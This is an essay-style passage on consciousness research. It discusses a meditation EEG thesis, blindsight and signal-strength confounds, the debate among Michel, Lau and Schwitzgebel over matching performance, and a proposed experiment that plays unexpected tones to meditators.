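The experiment Block wants might be possible with meditators who can see pictures without thinking about them. Kaplan (2020) tested this idea in *Meditation and the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, an undergraduate thesis at Reed College, where Pitts works. Kaplan first hoped to study a state without any cognition, but decided that too few meditators could reach it. They also could not recognise the state while they were in it, because recognising it requires cognition. The participants instead tried to see each picture without naming it, remembering it or thinking about it.

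The pandemic cut recruitment short, leaving four Buddhist meditators, with an average of 18,000 hours of practice, and eight controls. They saw 600 images for 200 milliseconds each, split equally between faces of four US presidents, striped patches and blank squares. A surprise memory test then checked that the meditators had not ignored the images. In the second half, everyone saw the same kinds of images but pressed one button for faces and another for patches.

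| Average voltage in the P3b period (microvolts) | Faces | Patches | Blank squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Task | 4.14 | 3.22 | 1.24 |

With no task, the responses to faces and patches did not differ significantly from the response to blanks, but with a task both were clearly larger. These results combine all 12 participants, because four meditators were too few to compare the groups statistically.

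Kaplan had expected the controls to keep thinking about the presidents and therefore show a P3b even without a task. On visual inspection, however, their P3b was also largely absent. Removing the task seems to have been enough to suppress it, so the thesis supports the earlier work on the P3b but provides little evidence about what meditation adds. The meditators' P3b also looked smaller than the controls' during the task. Kaplan suggests that meditation may have reduced unnecessary thinking, but age could also explain the difference, since the P3b tends to shrink with age and the meditators were 34 to 74 years old while the controls were 18 to 23.

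Kaplan also trained a classifier to work out from the EEG what people were looking at. It could distinguish faces from patches between about 40 and 1,175 milliseconds after the image appeared, even with no task. It could also identify which president was on the screen, with up to about 36 per cent accuracy when chance was 25 per cent. It could do this until about 500 milliseconds after the image appeared without a task, and until about 600 with one. It did little or no better than chance at telling one patch from another.

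Kaplan considers the timing consistent with GNWT, which places conscious processing between about 300 and 600 milliseconds. This support is weak because the information was present well before 300 milliseconds, and the brain can carry information about a face without the person experiencing the face. The classifier also used electrodes from the whole scalp, so the result does not show whether the information was in frontal or sensory areas.

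### Signal strength and blindsight

Even if researchers could remove all effects of reporting, seen pictures would still tend to produce a stronger signal than unseen ones. *Signal strength* here means how well a person can discriminate a stimulus, which depends on attention and the state of the brain as well as how bright or loud the stimulus is.

In *blindsight*, which can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, patients seem not to experience a stimulus even when its signal is strong enough to guide their guesses. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives an example in which researchers flash an X or an O in the blind part of a patient's visual field. The patient says they saw nothing but, when asked to guess the letter, may be right up to 90 per cent of the time in some tasks.

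Some philosophers doubt that these patients see nothing. Phillips (2020), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that they have poor conscious vision. They might deny seeing because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. Signal detection theory makes this possibility precise. It measures sensitivity as

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where *H* is how often a person says "seen" when there was a stimulus, *F* is how often they say it when there was none, and z converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve. Someone with *H* = 84 per cent and *F* = 16 per cent has a *d*′ of about 2. So does someone far more cautious, with *H* = 2.3 per cent and *F* = 0.003 per cent. If they had to choose which of two moments contained the stimulus, both should be right about 92 per cent of the time, although the second person almost always denies seeing it.

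Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some of the studies this way. Lau replies elsewhere that patients don't perform as signal detection theory would lead us to expect, and that some of them avoid obstacles they deny seeing.

#### The case for matching

The philosopher Matthias Michel argues that signal strength undermines most attempts to show what consciousness is for. Grilo (2026), *Consciousness doesn't do that*, is a summary, approved by Michel, of his paper of the same name. One of its examples is *trace conditioning*, in which a person learns that one stimulus predicts another despite a gap between them. Distracted people often fail to learn this, and some researchers concluded that such learning requires consciousness. Michel's simpler explanation is that distraction weakens the signal, and that learning across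 a gap needs a stronger signal because it is harder than learning without a gap. Trace conditioning has even occurred under anaesthesia.

His remedy is to compare conditions in which people discriminate a stimulus equally well but experience it less clearly, or not at all, in one of them. Researchers did this with GY, a patient with blindsight, by matching his performance in the intact and blind parts of his visual field. GY was still worse at betting on his own accuracy in the blind part. Signal strength can't easily explain that difference, so judging one's own accuracy may depend on consciousness.

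Lau also wants researchers to match performance across conditions. According to BJPS Review of Books' *Hakwan Lau, In Consciousness We Trust*, he regards differences in people's ability to do a task as the most serious and least addressed confound in the field. He and Richard Passingham reported *relative blindsight* in people with normal vision, who performed equally well in two conditions but said they saw the stimulus more often in one. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, reply that people may have changed their standard for saying "seen". Matching performance therefore removes one confound but may leave others.

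#### Height and bone length

Michel and Lau both discuss a more basic objection, which is that matching signal strength might remove the difference in consciousness that researchers want to study. Researchers testing whether height helps people play basketball could reasonably compare tall and short players with the same skin colour. But if they compared only players with the same bone length, there would be almost no difference in height left to study.

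Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength are not the same thing, because blindsight shows that one can change without the other. Schwitzgebel finds this too quick, because height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, since the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. Comparing the same players in the morning and at night would hold bone length constant, but it would miss most of the effect of height and add time of day as a confound.

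The problem is especially clear for GNWT. If broadcasting makes it possible to tell an X from an O, discriminability is part of what makes the letter conscious, and matching it would remove some of the consciousness that researchers wanted to study. Schwitzgebel concludes that using matched experiments to argue against GNWT is circular, because the method is safe only if GNWT is false. He argues only that cases like blindsight are not enough to show that signal strength is a confound, without claiming that it is harmless or that GNWT is true.

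In the discussion below the post, Michel replies that GNWT's supporters can't claim that all discrimination depends on the workspace, because they accept that people discriminate some things unconsciously. Chalmers adds that a strong signal may cause an experience that makes planning possible. Signal strength and consciousness would then both help explain planning.

Michel also makes a more modest demand that is hard to reject, which is that researchers should at least make sure the unseen stimulus leaves a usable signal. Otherwise, an experimenter could make stimuli "unconscious" by having people close their eyes, and all vision would seem to require consciousness. If there is a usable signal and a difference survives exact matching, as the difference in GY's betting did, that is good evidence of something beyond signal strength. If the difference disappears, the result is ambiguous, because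 the researchers may have removed either a confound or part of consciousness.

### Without a stimulus

A meditator in pure awareness has no picture to discriminate, so a stronger response to a picture can't explain the results. The meditator also reports nothing until afterwards, so the recording need not include the activity involved in pressing a button. Block's objection has less force too, because a meditator who silently thinks "this is pure awareness" is having a thought, and by the strict definition the state has already ended. But people may have such thoughts without remembering them.

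A version of the signal-strength confound could return if Metzinger is right that pure awareness represents alertness. A very alert meditator might have a stronger internal signal of alertness, and researchers might mistake brain activity that tracks this signal for activity that tracks the experience.

Without a stimulus, researchers lose their independent check on a report. When a patient with blindsight denies seeing the letter X, researchers know that it was there, and the patient's guesses show how much of it the brain registered. A meditator who reports being aware of nothing has no letter to guess, so researchers have no score to compare with the report and no performance to match with that of an unconscious person. Eye movements can't replace the report either, because researchers would first need trustworthy reports to learn which movements go with pure awareness.

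### An unexpected tone

Researchers could restore part of the check by adding a stimulus the meditator does not expect. Suppose that experienced meditators on a retreat wear EEG caps during many sittings. In some they aim for pure awareness, in others they follow their breath, and in others they nap. In half of the sittings, a short tone, either high or low, sounds at an unpredictable moment, loud enough for the person to hear easily when listening. Two seconds later, a bell ends the sitting. In the other half, the bell comes without a tone.

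After the bell, the person describes what they were experiencing just before it, says whether there was a tone, and guesses its pitch even if they heard nothing. The researchers use the sittings without a tone to measure how often people report one anyway, so that they can calculate *d*′. They can then compare the answers with the brain's response.

| Early brain response | Answers | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
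|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Heard the tone and named its pitch | Sounds could still enter experience | The meditator was waiting for a tone |
| Normal | Heard nothing but guessed the pitch well | The brain processed the tone without a reported experience, as in blindsight | The meditator was cautious, or heard the tone and forgot it |
| Normal | Heard nothing and guessed at chance | The tone reached the cortex but had little further effect | The meditator forgot both the tone and its pitch |
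| Weak or absent | Heard nothing and guessed at chance | The brain was shutting out sounds, as a report of no perception would lead one to expect | The meditator was asleep or briefly unconscious |

The theories would disagree about the two middle outcomes. *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* explains that an early response to a sound can count as a sign of experience under recurrent processing theory, but only as preconscious processing under GNWT. A recurrent processing theorist could therefore say that the meditator heard the tone but could not report it, while a GNWT theorist could accept that the meditator heard nothing.

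In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) found that the same sound sets off lasting brain activity from about 250 milliseconds on some trials but not on others, even when listeners have no task. If this late activity followed the tone in someone who denied hearing it, GNWT's supporters would have reason to suspect that the person had heard it and forgotten.

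The sittings in which meditators attend to their breath are essential because ordinary meditation already changes how the brain responds to sounds. *A Critical Analysis on Characterizing the Meditation Experience Through the Electroencephalogram* describes a study of the P300, the family of brain waves that includes the P3b. Meditators had larger P300 responses than controls when they had to detect tones, but their P300 fell when they ignored the tones and attended to their breath. *Automatic Sensory Predictions* reports that even some early responses shrink during mindfulness meditation, whereas the jhāna study found a larger automatic response to unexpected sounds. A weak response would therefore be informative about pure awareness only if it were weaker than the response during ordinary meditation.

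None of the outcomes would show that the meditator was conscious before the tone, because the tone tests only whether hearing was absent, as reported. Someone in a cessation might also produce a weak response and remember no tone. The naps would at least show whether the same people give similar answers and have similar brain responses when asleep.

The tone would probably end the state in many cases. If the meditator hears it, as with the knock at the door, the experience has content and is no longer minimal by the strict definition. The experiment can still work, because the early brain response depends on the state the meditator was in when the tone arrived.

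But each sitting could then supply only one useful tone. In most studies of this kind, researchers play a steady stream instead. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* describes a design with about one tone a second while people meditate or read a newspaper. This yields hundreds of responses, but people get used to the tones and might stop noticing them whatever state they are in.

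With single tones, the averages would be noisy. If the background EEG varies by about 10 microvolts from one tone to the next, the uncertainty in an average of *n* responses is

10/√*n* microvolts.

After 25 tones, the uncertainty would be 2 microvolts, half the size of the response to faces in Kaplan's task. If half of the sittings included a tone, and the meditator reached pure awareness in half of those, 25 usable tones would take about 100 sittings per person, not counting the naps and the sittings with attention to the breath.
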